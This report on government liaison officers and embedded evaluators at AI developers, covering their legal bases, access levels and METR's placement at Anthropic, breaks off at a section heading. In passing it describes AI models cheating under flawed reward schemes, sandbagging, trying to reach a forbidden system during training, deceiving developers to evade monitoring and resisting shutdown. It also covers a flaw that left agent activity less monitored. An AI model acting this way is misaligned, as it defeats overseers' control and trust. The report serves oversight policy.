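# Liaison officers in AI laboratories and foreign governments as a means of AI safety oversight

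## What a liaison officer for AI safety is, and which posts exist today

A liaison officer for AI safety is a government official who works at or beside an AI company, or a foreign government's AI testing body, and reports home on how safe AI systems are. The idea comes from police forces, armies and regulators, which have long posted people to one another. In AI it is still mostly a proposal, and existing posts cover only parts of the role.

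A liaison officer for AI safety might be an engineer from a government testing institute who has a desk at a company that trains AI models. She would sit in on some of the meetings where staff discuss whether a new model is ready for customers, and when a test went badly, she could ask the person who ran it why, face to face. The government would pay her and give her instructions, but the company could ask her to leave.

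A country with no large AI company of its own might post an official to a partner government's safety institute for two years. He would work among the people who test models before public release, hear their concerns, and pass on to his ministry as much as the partner allows, all without ever entering a company.

Both officials fit the same definition of a liaison officer, someone who is employed by one body (the sending body) and works at or near another (the host) with the host's agreement. Because the sending body is the employer, the officer answers to it when the two bodies want different things. Working at or near the host distinguishes the officer from an analyst at home who reads the company's publications. The host's consent matters most for what follows, because a host that can refuse the post can also decide which rooms, documents and computer systems the officer can use. The officer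 therefore has no right of inspection, meaning first-hand examination of models, logs, code or training records, unless the host grants one.

Several neighbouring jobs look much the same from across the room. The table gives the usual arrangement for each, though individual contracts vary.

| Role | Who employs | Who pays | What the person may see | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison officer | Sending body | Sending body | What the host agrees to show | Sending body |
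| Secondee (a person lent to another organisation to do a job there) | Home body on paper; the host directs the daily work | Home body or host, by agreement | What the job requires | Mainly the host |
| Technology attaché (a diplomat who deals with the tech industry) | A government, usually its foreign ministry | That government | Public material, and what companies say in meetings | The home government |
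| Resident inspector (an official stationed at a regulated site) | A regulator | The regulator, often out of fees on the industry | Whatever the law opens to inspection | The regulator |
| Embedded evaluator (an outside assessor working inside a developer) | A nonprofit or a private firm | The evaluator's funders, or the developer | Close to what an employee sees | The developer and the evaluator's organisation; others if the contract allows |

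A post can move from one row to another. If the host puts a liaison officer on a project team and starts setting her deadlines, she has in effect become a secondee, and her reports home will probably contain less.

### From training to release

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general AI models. Training starts with computers adjusting billions of numbers inside the model, called model weights, until it predicts an enormous body of text well. Developers guard the weights closely because anyone who copies them and has the right hardware can run the model.

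Staff then train the model further, partly on examples of good answers and partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a practice setting, called an environment, and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. If the environment is poorly designed and the scoring program also rewards cheating, the model learns to cheat.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is pursuing something it should not, although it is an imperfect guide to what produced the answer. Customers often get only a summary of it.

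Internal deployment means that the company's own staff use the model, for instance to write code or run experiments. It can begin well before customers get access, and it can go on without any release at all. In pre-release testing, which many documents call pre-deployment testing, the company and sometimes outsiders check a nearly finished model before launch. The two can overlap, so staff may already be using a model that is still in pre-release testing.

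A company can release a model to selected users only. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it was extremely good at finding critical software vulnerabilities, but gave it to a group of American companies, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026).

### The institutions

The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models. Its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. Its staff test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or attack computer networks, whether it can carry out long tasks by itself, and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. The institute depends on AI companies'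 cooperation because no British statute obliges them to hand over a model.

The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reports that on 3 June 2025 the department announced the institute's replacement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) presented this as a reform of the existing institute under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The center's own page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

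CAISI and CAISSI are the older and newer names of the same body. The extra S probably comes from the executive order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records. The new name was in use by 12 October, the date of CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, so the change most likely happened in the two weeks between.

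CAISI's task is to be the industry's main contact in the US government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests before release. NIST also gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and this matters for any European official posted there. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and reported that it had no permanent leader. The center therefore has few people to spare for postings.

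The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024. Unlike the British and American bodies, it is backed by a statute. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents from developers and evaluate their models.

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI models can do unaided and investigates how they behave. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued for permanent outside oversight of AI companies in an essay of September 2026. He considers METR the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator. He thinks Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, is some way behind METR in breadth, and that the rest of the field is far from able to do the whole job.

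### What someone inside could add

These institutes already test models from outside, so a person inside has to supply something that testing does not. Britain's AI Security Institute describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of one system, and considers the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe based on such an evaluation. Even a thorough tester may miss abilities that a skilled user could later draw out with better prompts, extra software tools or further training.

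Time for testing is also short. The institute's pilot scheme, which it described as a work in progress, began with automated tests that took one to two weeks, including the report. A surprising result called for another one to two weeks of more manual work. Only a large jump in ability or a worrying finding called for the full programme of expert attacks on the model, sometimes with trials on human users, which could take several weeks. A company close to its launch date may not want to wait for the full programme.

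Still, outsiders can learn a good deal. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI developed with the US center. It has 600 realistic chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a harmless or a dangerous purpose. Scale ran it on roughly 30 frontier models, the best of which answered about 67% of the questions correctly. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected the models to refuse where risk was high and benefit low, but found no such pattern.

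That is a real safety finding, and it did not require an official stationed at a developer. But it doesn't explain why the models behave this way. Staff may have noticed and accepted more risky answers in exchange for fewer annoying refusals, or nobody may have looked. An official who knows the team could ask them before the next model repeats the problem.

Leicht argues more broadly that many of the worst risks come from choices about how to set up a training run or a reinforcement learning environment, so a government may want to step in long before deployment. He therefore wants oversight of the whole company, with a few outsiders permanently on its messaging system, reading logs and asking executives for conversations. Internal deployment strengthens his case, because testing tied to release dates can entirely miss a model that a company is using internally. About a week after releasing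 GPT-6 Astra, then its newest public model, OpenAI revealed that it already had a stronger one working internally on famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

He also describes what happens when outsiders arrive only after something has gone wrong. He complains that evaluators whom developers invited to investigate had only six days, and then had to spend their time explaining what they had not been allowed to do. Someone already in place would at least know whom to ask on the first day.

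The timing argument seems right, because testing a finished model cannot change how it was trained. It is weaker as an argument for a liaison officer in particular. Governments could get some of the same benefit by testing earlier and more often, and the British institute itself suggests testing at intervals across a model's whole life. An officer who can enter the building but isn't invited to the relevant meetings will learn of decisions no earlier than anyone else.

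Leicht would give the role to third-party evaluators such as METR rather than to government officials. He argues that the US government lacks the expertise and that its departments are fighting over who runs AI policy, so a team inside one of them could end up sidelined. Evaluators also have a rapport with company staff that officials lack. He predicts that a company chat channel "would go quiet" if a government employee joined it. Finally, he finds it too intrusive for the state to sit inside private companies, and values a layer of separation between them.

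Some of these objections apply more widely than others. The objection about expertise concerns Washington in 2026. The British institute, which claims one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, could send people with the technical knowledge to talk to the engineers. The silent chat channel is a plausible guess that only an actual posting would test. The worry about state intrusion is a matter of principle and applies to any government, but consent weakens it somewhat, since a company that can end the post is in a different position from one that cannot refuse an inspector. Leicht also concedes that somebody in government would have to watch the evaluators, so governments would still need officials who understand the companies, wherever those officials work.

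### Posts that exist

As of November 2026, no government is publicly known to keep a liaison officer permanently inside a frontier developer, though an unannounced arrangement is possible. The people known to work inside a developer on similar terms are embedded evaluators, most notably METR's at Anthropic, and they answer to a nonprofit.

Governments do have staff near the laboratories. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, announced a San Francisco office for the UK institute on 20 May 2024. Fowle (2024), in *UK Government opens AI Safety Institute in San Francisco*, reported that it would open that summer with a technical team under a research director and complement the London headquarters. The Independent's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco office* gave the purpose as getting closer to the big technology companies. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing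 our San Francisco office* instead lists hiring first, followed by close work with the American institute and contact with other researchers. Staff in such an office fit the definition above by employer and location, but no company hosts them. What they see inside a developer depends on separate agreements with that developer.

Denmark and the EU have diplomatic liaison posts for technology. Denmark created the post of technology ambassador in 2017 and gave it an office in Silicon Valley. The EU opened an office in San Francisco in September 2022 to deal with technology companies and explain European digital rules to them. Both fit the table's definition of a technology attaché. They cover the whole industry, from online platforms to data protection, and AI safety is one subject among many. For safety oversight, they are useful mainly for their contacts.

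There is even less public evidence of liaison posts between governments. When the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing, they said they would explore exchanges of personnel. Neither appears to have published details of a standing exchange post since, so as far as the public record shows, a two-year posting for an official at a partner's institute is still only a plan.

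China is at best a partial exception. Leicht writes that the Chinese Communist Party places political officials in companies across most of the industry, and he cites this as a reason for Americans to keep their own government out. Such an official is a poor match for a liaison officer because the company is hardly free to refuse him and his job is political supervision, whether or not model safety ever comes up.

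## The legal basis of the post

A party official in a Chinese company can stay whether or not the managers want him. A liaison officer needs a different basis for her post, which could be a voluntary agreement, a contract, a statute or diplomatic accreditation. These differ in whether she may enter the company at all, which questions it must answer, what happens if it refuses, and who can end her posting.

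A request for a log illustrates the differences. Suppose an officer hears over lunch that, during a recent training run, a model ignored its instructions and tried to get into a computer system that was off limits. She asks for the run's log, an automatic record of what the model did at each step. The company hesitates, partly because the log would also reveal a good deal about how it trains its models.

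| Basis | Right to enter the company | Questions the company must answer | If it refuses the log | Who can end the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | None | None | No legal consequence | Either side, at any time |
| Contract | Whatever the contract grants | Those the contract covers | Breach of contract | Usually either side, after notice |
| Statute | Only if the statute grants one | Those within the regulator's powers | Typically a fine or a court order | The regulator or the legislature |
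| Diplomatic accreditation | None | None | No legal consequence | The sending or the receiving state |

### Voluntary agreement

The closest existing arrangement is the set of testing agreements between American developers and CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic made the first in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model would do for someone who had bypassed them. By May, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

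The access to models is generous, but the announcement does not mention stationing anyone at a company, and no law backs the arrangement. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the agreements are not contracts and that a company can withdraw at any time. The center cannot subpoena documents or block a release. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson described the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as "updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding, which normally record intentions without creating legally enforceable duties. The parties had renegotiated them to fit the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI plan, so the terms can change with the administration as well as with the company.

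*The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) provides some early evidence of how well such promises hold. Leading developers pledged in 2023 to give the British institute access to their models. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared anything before launch. Haven also noted that the full text of the first American agreements was not public, and that the press release mentioned no consequence for a company that disregarded the test results.

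In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump instructed officials to design a second voluntary scheme, for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or pre-clearance. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that officials had not published the resulting framework, and on 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates asked the president to release it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it provides for visiting staff. Access 30 days before release would in any case come too late for a training run that went wrong months earlier.

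The third arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, did not sign. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the Accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described the Accord as voluntary in December.

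A government officer has no role in that structure, since the reports go to the company's own board, though she might conceivably be given one through the third layer. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common government-appointed auditor. Under that wording, a company could choose a safety institute as its auditor or evaluator, but the decision would be the company's.

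Under any of these arrangements, the company can refuse the officer's request for the log. It might instead offer a summary, or half an hour with the engineer who looked into the episode, and she would have no legal grounds to complain. Her institute could report the refusal to a minister, but it would risk losing early access to the next model. The Next Web describes fear of legislation as the real incentive to cooperate, and notes that the threat is less credible under an administration that says it prefers light regulation.

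### Contract

A contract between the sending body and the company would turn some of these courtesies into obligations. No such post is publicly known, so this is a sketch of how one could work. The parties would sign a confidentiality agreement, in which the officer and her employer promise to protect what she learns, and an access agreement listing the offices, meetings and records open to her. Anthropic already sorts the access it gives outside evaluators into tiers, and a government could ask for something similar.

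Whether a request for logs succeeds would depend on the wording of the clause. If it promises "reasonable cooperation on safety matters", the company could easily provide a summary and call that reasonable. A better clause would name the records, for example the logs of any run in which the company's own monitoring flagged unauthorised behaviour, and set a deadline of perhaps five working days. It would also specify who decides when the company objects that a log contains trade secrets. Otherwise, the company could use that objection to withhold most of what it had promised.

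If the company still refuses, it has broken the contract, which puts the officer in a stronger position than if there were no contract. A lawsuit would probably be a poor remedy, though. Damages compensate for a measurable loss, and it is hard to put a monetary value on a government not seeing a log. A court might order the company to produce the document, but that could take months, and by then the company may have trained another model. It would be more practical to require a named executive to give written reasons for each refusal, with a copy to the head of the sending body, because few executives would want to sign many of them.

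The company would normally insist on a right to end the contract, and confidentiality duties usually continue after the officer's access ends. A company could therefore send the officer home the same week she asked an awkward question and still forbid her to discuss what she had seen. Sending bodies should bargain hard over the termination clause. A three-month notice period, with existing access maintained, would at least stop a company from ending the post to avoid one request. The contract should also let the officer tell her own employer that a request was pending when the notice arrived.

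A government needs something to trade for such terms. It could offer testing expertise or intelligence about hackers, and if it buys the company's models, it could make access a condition of the purchase. Leicht suggests that the US government give outside evaluators official standing and money by formalising its relations with them, first through memoranda and then through contracts or Other Transaction Authority (a legal route round ordinary procurement rules). But a contract between the government and an evaluator does not bind the developer, who would still have to agree to give the evaluator access.

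### Statute

Only a statute can oblige an unwilling company to cooperate. The strongest powers now in force belong to the European Union. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply with the Act. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

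Neither article gives an official the right to enter a company's building or to be based there. EU competition law, by contrast, allows the Commission's inspectors to enter business premises. A request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, and an official can send it from Brussels. The one opening for a liaison officer is the "structured dialogue" that the AI Office may start with the provider before making a formal demand. Ahead of an evaluation, this dialogue can cover internal testing and safeguards, and someone stationed near the company would be well placed to conduct it.

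The log request has a fair chance of succeeding here. The Commission would have to explain why it needs the log, probably by citing the duty of providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks and document serious incidents. A company that ignored the demand or sent a misleading extract would risk a fine. Its one respectable defence would be that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and that the run produced such a model. The Commission would presumably reply that the risk duties apply while a model is on its way to market, and the outcome might depend on whether the company ever meant to sell it. Only the Commission can use these powers, so a British or American officer who wanted the same log could not invoke them.

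American states have so far relied on auditors. Crowell & Moring identifies Illinois as the state that requires safety audits, under SB 315. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 concern who may do the checking. The firm describes the laws signed there in autumn 2026 as creating a process to validate AI auditors, and Leicht counts California among the states adopting independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess developers with official approval. On these descriptions, an auditor examines the company and then leaves. None of the three measures appears to give a government official a permanent place inside the company, so an officer who wanted the log would depend on an auditor having asked for it.

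Congress has passed nothing comparable. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A "large frontier developer" is a company that over the past 36 months took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance. "Very large" developers, for which the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also face ongoing assessments by licensed verification organisations, according to a summary by the legislative tracking service BillTrack50.

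"Ongoing" could in practice mean that someone is at the company for much of the year. But that person would work for a private verifier, which must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence from a new under secretary of commerce. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an earlier draft required developers to give verifiers "sufficient access to company materials". That phrase is broad enough to include training logs, but its vagueness leaves room for dispute.

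Under the bill, the officer's best hope would be to show that the episode was a "critical safety incident". The definition covers loss of control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, provided this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The under secretary would receive incident reports, according to a guide to the bill as introduced (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A model that broke into an outside system and resisted shutdown would very likely qualify. One that tried to access a forbidden system, failed and carried on with its work might not, although an officer would learn a good deal from that log too. An incident report is also the company's own account, so the officer might still not see the log.

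Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An officer inside the company might give the first warning but would have no power to act on it.

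Other proposals come closer to putting officials in contact with the company's work. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that senators discussed letting the commerce secretary deploy government auditors to test products. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would require developers to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents. Her plan fits the log request better than the other proposals do. Anthropic's draft bill is more cautious. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would visit periodically and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. Only that department could then ask a federal judge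 to halt the model.

All of this may change soon. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It would also override only less strict state laws, whereas the July text would displace state auditing rules more widely. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Trump has suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, and Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

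### Diplomatic accreditation

A foreign government can also have its officer accredited, meaning the receiving state formally accepts the officer as a member of an embassy or consulate. Denmark's and the EU's technology envoys work on roughly this basis. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations covers embassies, and the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations covers consulates.

Under the 1961 treaty, an embassy may find out about conditions in the receiving state "by all lawful means" and report home. This clearly allows an officer to meet engineers over lunch, but not to enter a company uninvited or persuade an employee to copy a confidential log, because the same treaty requires diplomats to respect local law. An embassy conducts its official business through the foreign ministry or another ministry that the two states agree on. Accreditation therefore gives the officer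 a recognised channel to the American government but not to private companies, which have no obligation to answer his questions.

The host country cannot arrest or prosecute a liaison officer who is an embassy diplomat, and with a few exceptions nobody can sue him. An officer in San Francisco would more likely belong to a consulate, where immunity mostly covers only official acts. Either form of immunity could make a developer less willing to talk, because it might be unable to enforce a confidentiality agreement against the officer if he leaked a trade secret. His government can waive the immunity, and a careful developer would probably ask for a written waiver before showing him anything valuable.

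So the diplomat has no more right to the log than any other visitor and has to ask the company for it. He could also ask Washington to request it for him, but CAISI cannot compel the company either. Even if CAISI already had a copy, the terms on which it received the log might prevent it from sharing. The receiving state can expel him at any time without giving a reason, and the company can stop inviting him. For a post at a partner's safety institute, the two governments would more naturally agree the working terms in a memorandum, and accreditation would be optional.

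### Pressure from the White House

American developers currently do much of what Washington asks, and none of the four explains why. According to Leicht, the executive makes its wishes known, and the companies are too risk-averse to find out what would happen if they refused. He writes that what was once an executive order is now "a phone call from Susie Wiles", the White House chief of staff. He would use that power to get outside evaluators into the companies, and a government could also use it to place a liaison officer.

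The method needs no vote in Congress and can start immediately. It can also be used on matters that no agreement covers, such as models in internal use. It has worked on harder questions than this one. Reuters reports that in June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, although the testing agreements give the government no power to do so. Leicht thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would not risk their stock market listings by suing, and that Meta and xAI would not risk their relations with the administration. If the chief of staff wanted our officer to have the log, the officer would quite possibly have it the same day.

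But the officer cannot make the request herself, so somebody at that level has to want to make it, and officials preoccupied with a war or an election may not care about one training run. The White House might never contact a company it favours, while a company out of favour might suspect that the request had little to do with safety. Anthropic would have reason to suspect this, because the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web.

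Leicht calls the practice "not precisely constitutional" and likens it to a house of cards, though a surprisingly sturdy one. His argument about stock market listings suggests that the practice could fail once a company has completed its listing, because the company then has less to lose by going to court. For a foreign officer, the pressure may even work in the wrong direction. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to its Mythos model while the EU was demanding access for its own cyber defence, so the White House might also advise a willing developer against hosting a European official.

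Leicht treats the phone call as a stopgap. He hopes it will be followed by standards that the industry agrees under government guidance, and eventually by a law. For a liaison post, the sensible next step would be a contract, which the sending body should ask for early, while the company still worries about what might happen without one. Once a contract gives the officer a notice period and lists the records she may see, her access no longer depends on which official in Washington takes the call.

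## The access an officer can be given inside a developer

Both sides have to decide which records an officer may see before a contract can list them. Her access could range from an occasional briefing to a desk and a company laptop, and different kinds of access let her answer different questions. She needs access to the model to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon, and access to records and staff to find out whether anyone ignored a warning while training it.

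In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide outside testers' access into three parts: what they can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

The first part has three levels. With black-box access, testers can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. It also lets testers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. White-box access gives testers full access to the model, including the numbers it computes as it works.

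The information a developer shares can be graded as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. A company sharing minimal information only states what its internal tests found, while one sharing comprehensive information hands over the full reports and transcripts. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

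These form three levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. According to the paper, developers could offer AL2 today. As of January 2026, when the paper was written, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

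The framework is for people who test a model for dangerous abilities. A liaison officer also needs to know how the company behaves, so the levels of access for an officer are different.

| What the officer gets | Question she can begin to answer | Closest level in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | What does the company believe about its model? | Below AL1 |
| Documents | Does the company's evidence support its conclusions? | The information part of AL1 to AL3, depending on detail |
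| The released model | What can an ordinary user get it to do? | Below AL1, which starts before release |
| The model with safeguards removed | What could it do for someone who got past them? | AL1 |
| Chain of thought and internal logs | What has it done inside the company, and did anyone notice? | AL1 for chain of thought; no level for logs of internal use |
| Training records and staff interviews | Did training reward bad behaviour, and who accepted the risk? | AL3 for some records; no level for interviews |
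| Standing access to tools and discussions | Does the company do what it says, week after week? | No level |

The levels of access are ordered roughly by how much the company shares, which doesn't always match how much the officer learns. An officer can easily learn more from a frank internal document than from a month with the public model.

### What each rung adds

In a briefing, staff tell the officer what they have found and what worries them. She cannot know what they left out, but a briefing can still give her government time to prepare. For example, it might learn in March that a model due for release in June is unusually good at hacking.

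An officer with access to documents can check the developer's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI models speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the problem was a staff survey about how people used the models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

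A good reader can find such weaknesses without using a model, but it helps to be able to ask questions. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, it also had unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. An officer should ask from the start for the right to submit written questions about any document she receives, since this would be a small burden on the host.

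Anyone can query the released model, so the officer needs no special permission. But its safeguards may hide what it can do, and limits on use may prevent testers from running enough trials. Test results may also be a poor guide to how a model acts outside the settings tested, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

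Testing a model without its safeguards gives a better idea of the worst case. It also shows how much depends on the safeguards, which matter less if the model still cannot give useful instructions for a weapon. Governments already work with this level of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, along with design details and known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped the American team understand the system's architecture before testing the released version.

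An officer therefore adds little to the testing itself. She could still help by making sure that her institute's testers get the right version of the model early enough to use it. She could also press for grey-box or white-box access for them, which other kinds of access can't replace. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves) is very hard to find from questions and answers alone, even for testers who have the full training data.

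With internal logs, the officer can see what a model has done as well as what it could do. She can check which tasks staff gave it, which systems it touched and whether the company's monitoring raised an alarm. The raw chain of thought helps her tell whether a model is unable to do something or is deliberately underperforming. She needs this level of access to look into the incident she heard about over lunch, in which a model tried to get into a forbidden system during training.

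The log may not show why the model tried. To find out, she needs the training records, which could show that a scoring program had been rewarding this kind of shortcut. She also needs to talk to the staff. Suppose the records show that an engineer switched off a safety check for two days. It could have been a mistake, or a manager may have approved it because the check was slowing the run. The quickest way to find out is to ask the engineer, and the manager should not be present. Before its agreement with Anthropic became public, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, as Reuters reported.

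An officer with standing access does not need to know in advance what to ask for. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, the first such placement at a frontier developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw that made some agent activity much less likely to be monitored, which METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A company could build a copy of such a system for outsiders to test remotely, but the copy would soon be out of date because the company's internal systems change constantly.

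### METR at Anthropic

An arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 comes closest so far to the highest level of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement's aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

Six METR employees have office space and company laptops at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. They have roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

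The three main exclusions are customer data, legally privileged information (mostly confidential exchanges with lawyers) and model architecture (the model's design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

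The architecture exclusion is the one most likely to make a safety question harder to answer. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the chain of thought would become a poorer guide to its behaviour. The METR team would then need to know about the design, and would have to rely on Anthropic to make an exception.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined beforehand. CNA lists customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details among them, so these categories limit both what the team sees and what it may publish. A further term, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), makes the redaction right harder to abuse by letting METR describe the redactions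 publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

In return, the six accept binding agreements and work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the group's work. This separation has become more important since November, when METR also signed an agreement with OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals.

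METR is the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Narrow investigations of particular subjects | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier |

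SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, which is investing in evaluation alongside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

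METR's terms were probably not Anthropic's opening offer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic said the sources' account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

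METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before it got its desks. A safety institute that wants to place an officer could also start by reviewing a developer's documents, which would let the developer see how the institute handles secrets and criticism.

### Which terms a government could copy

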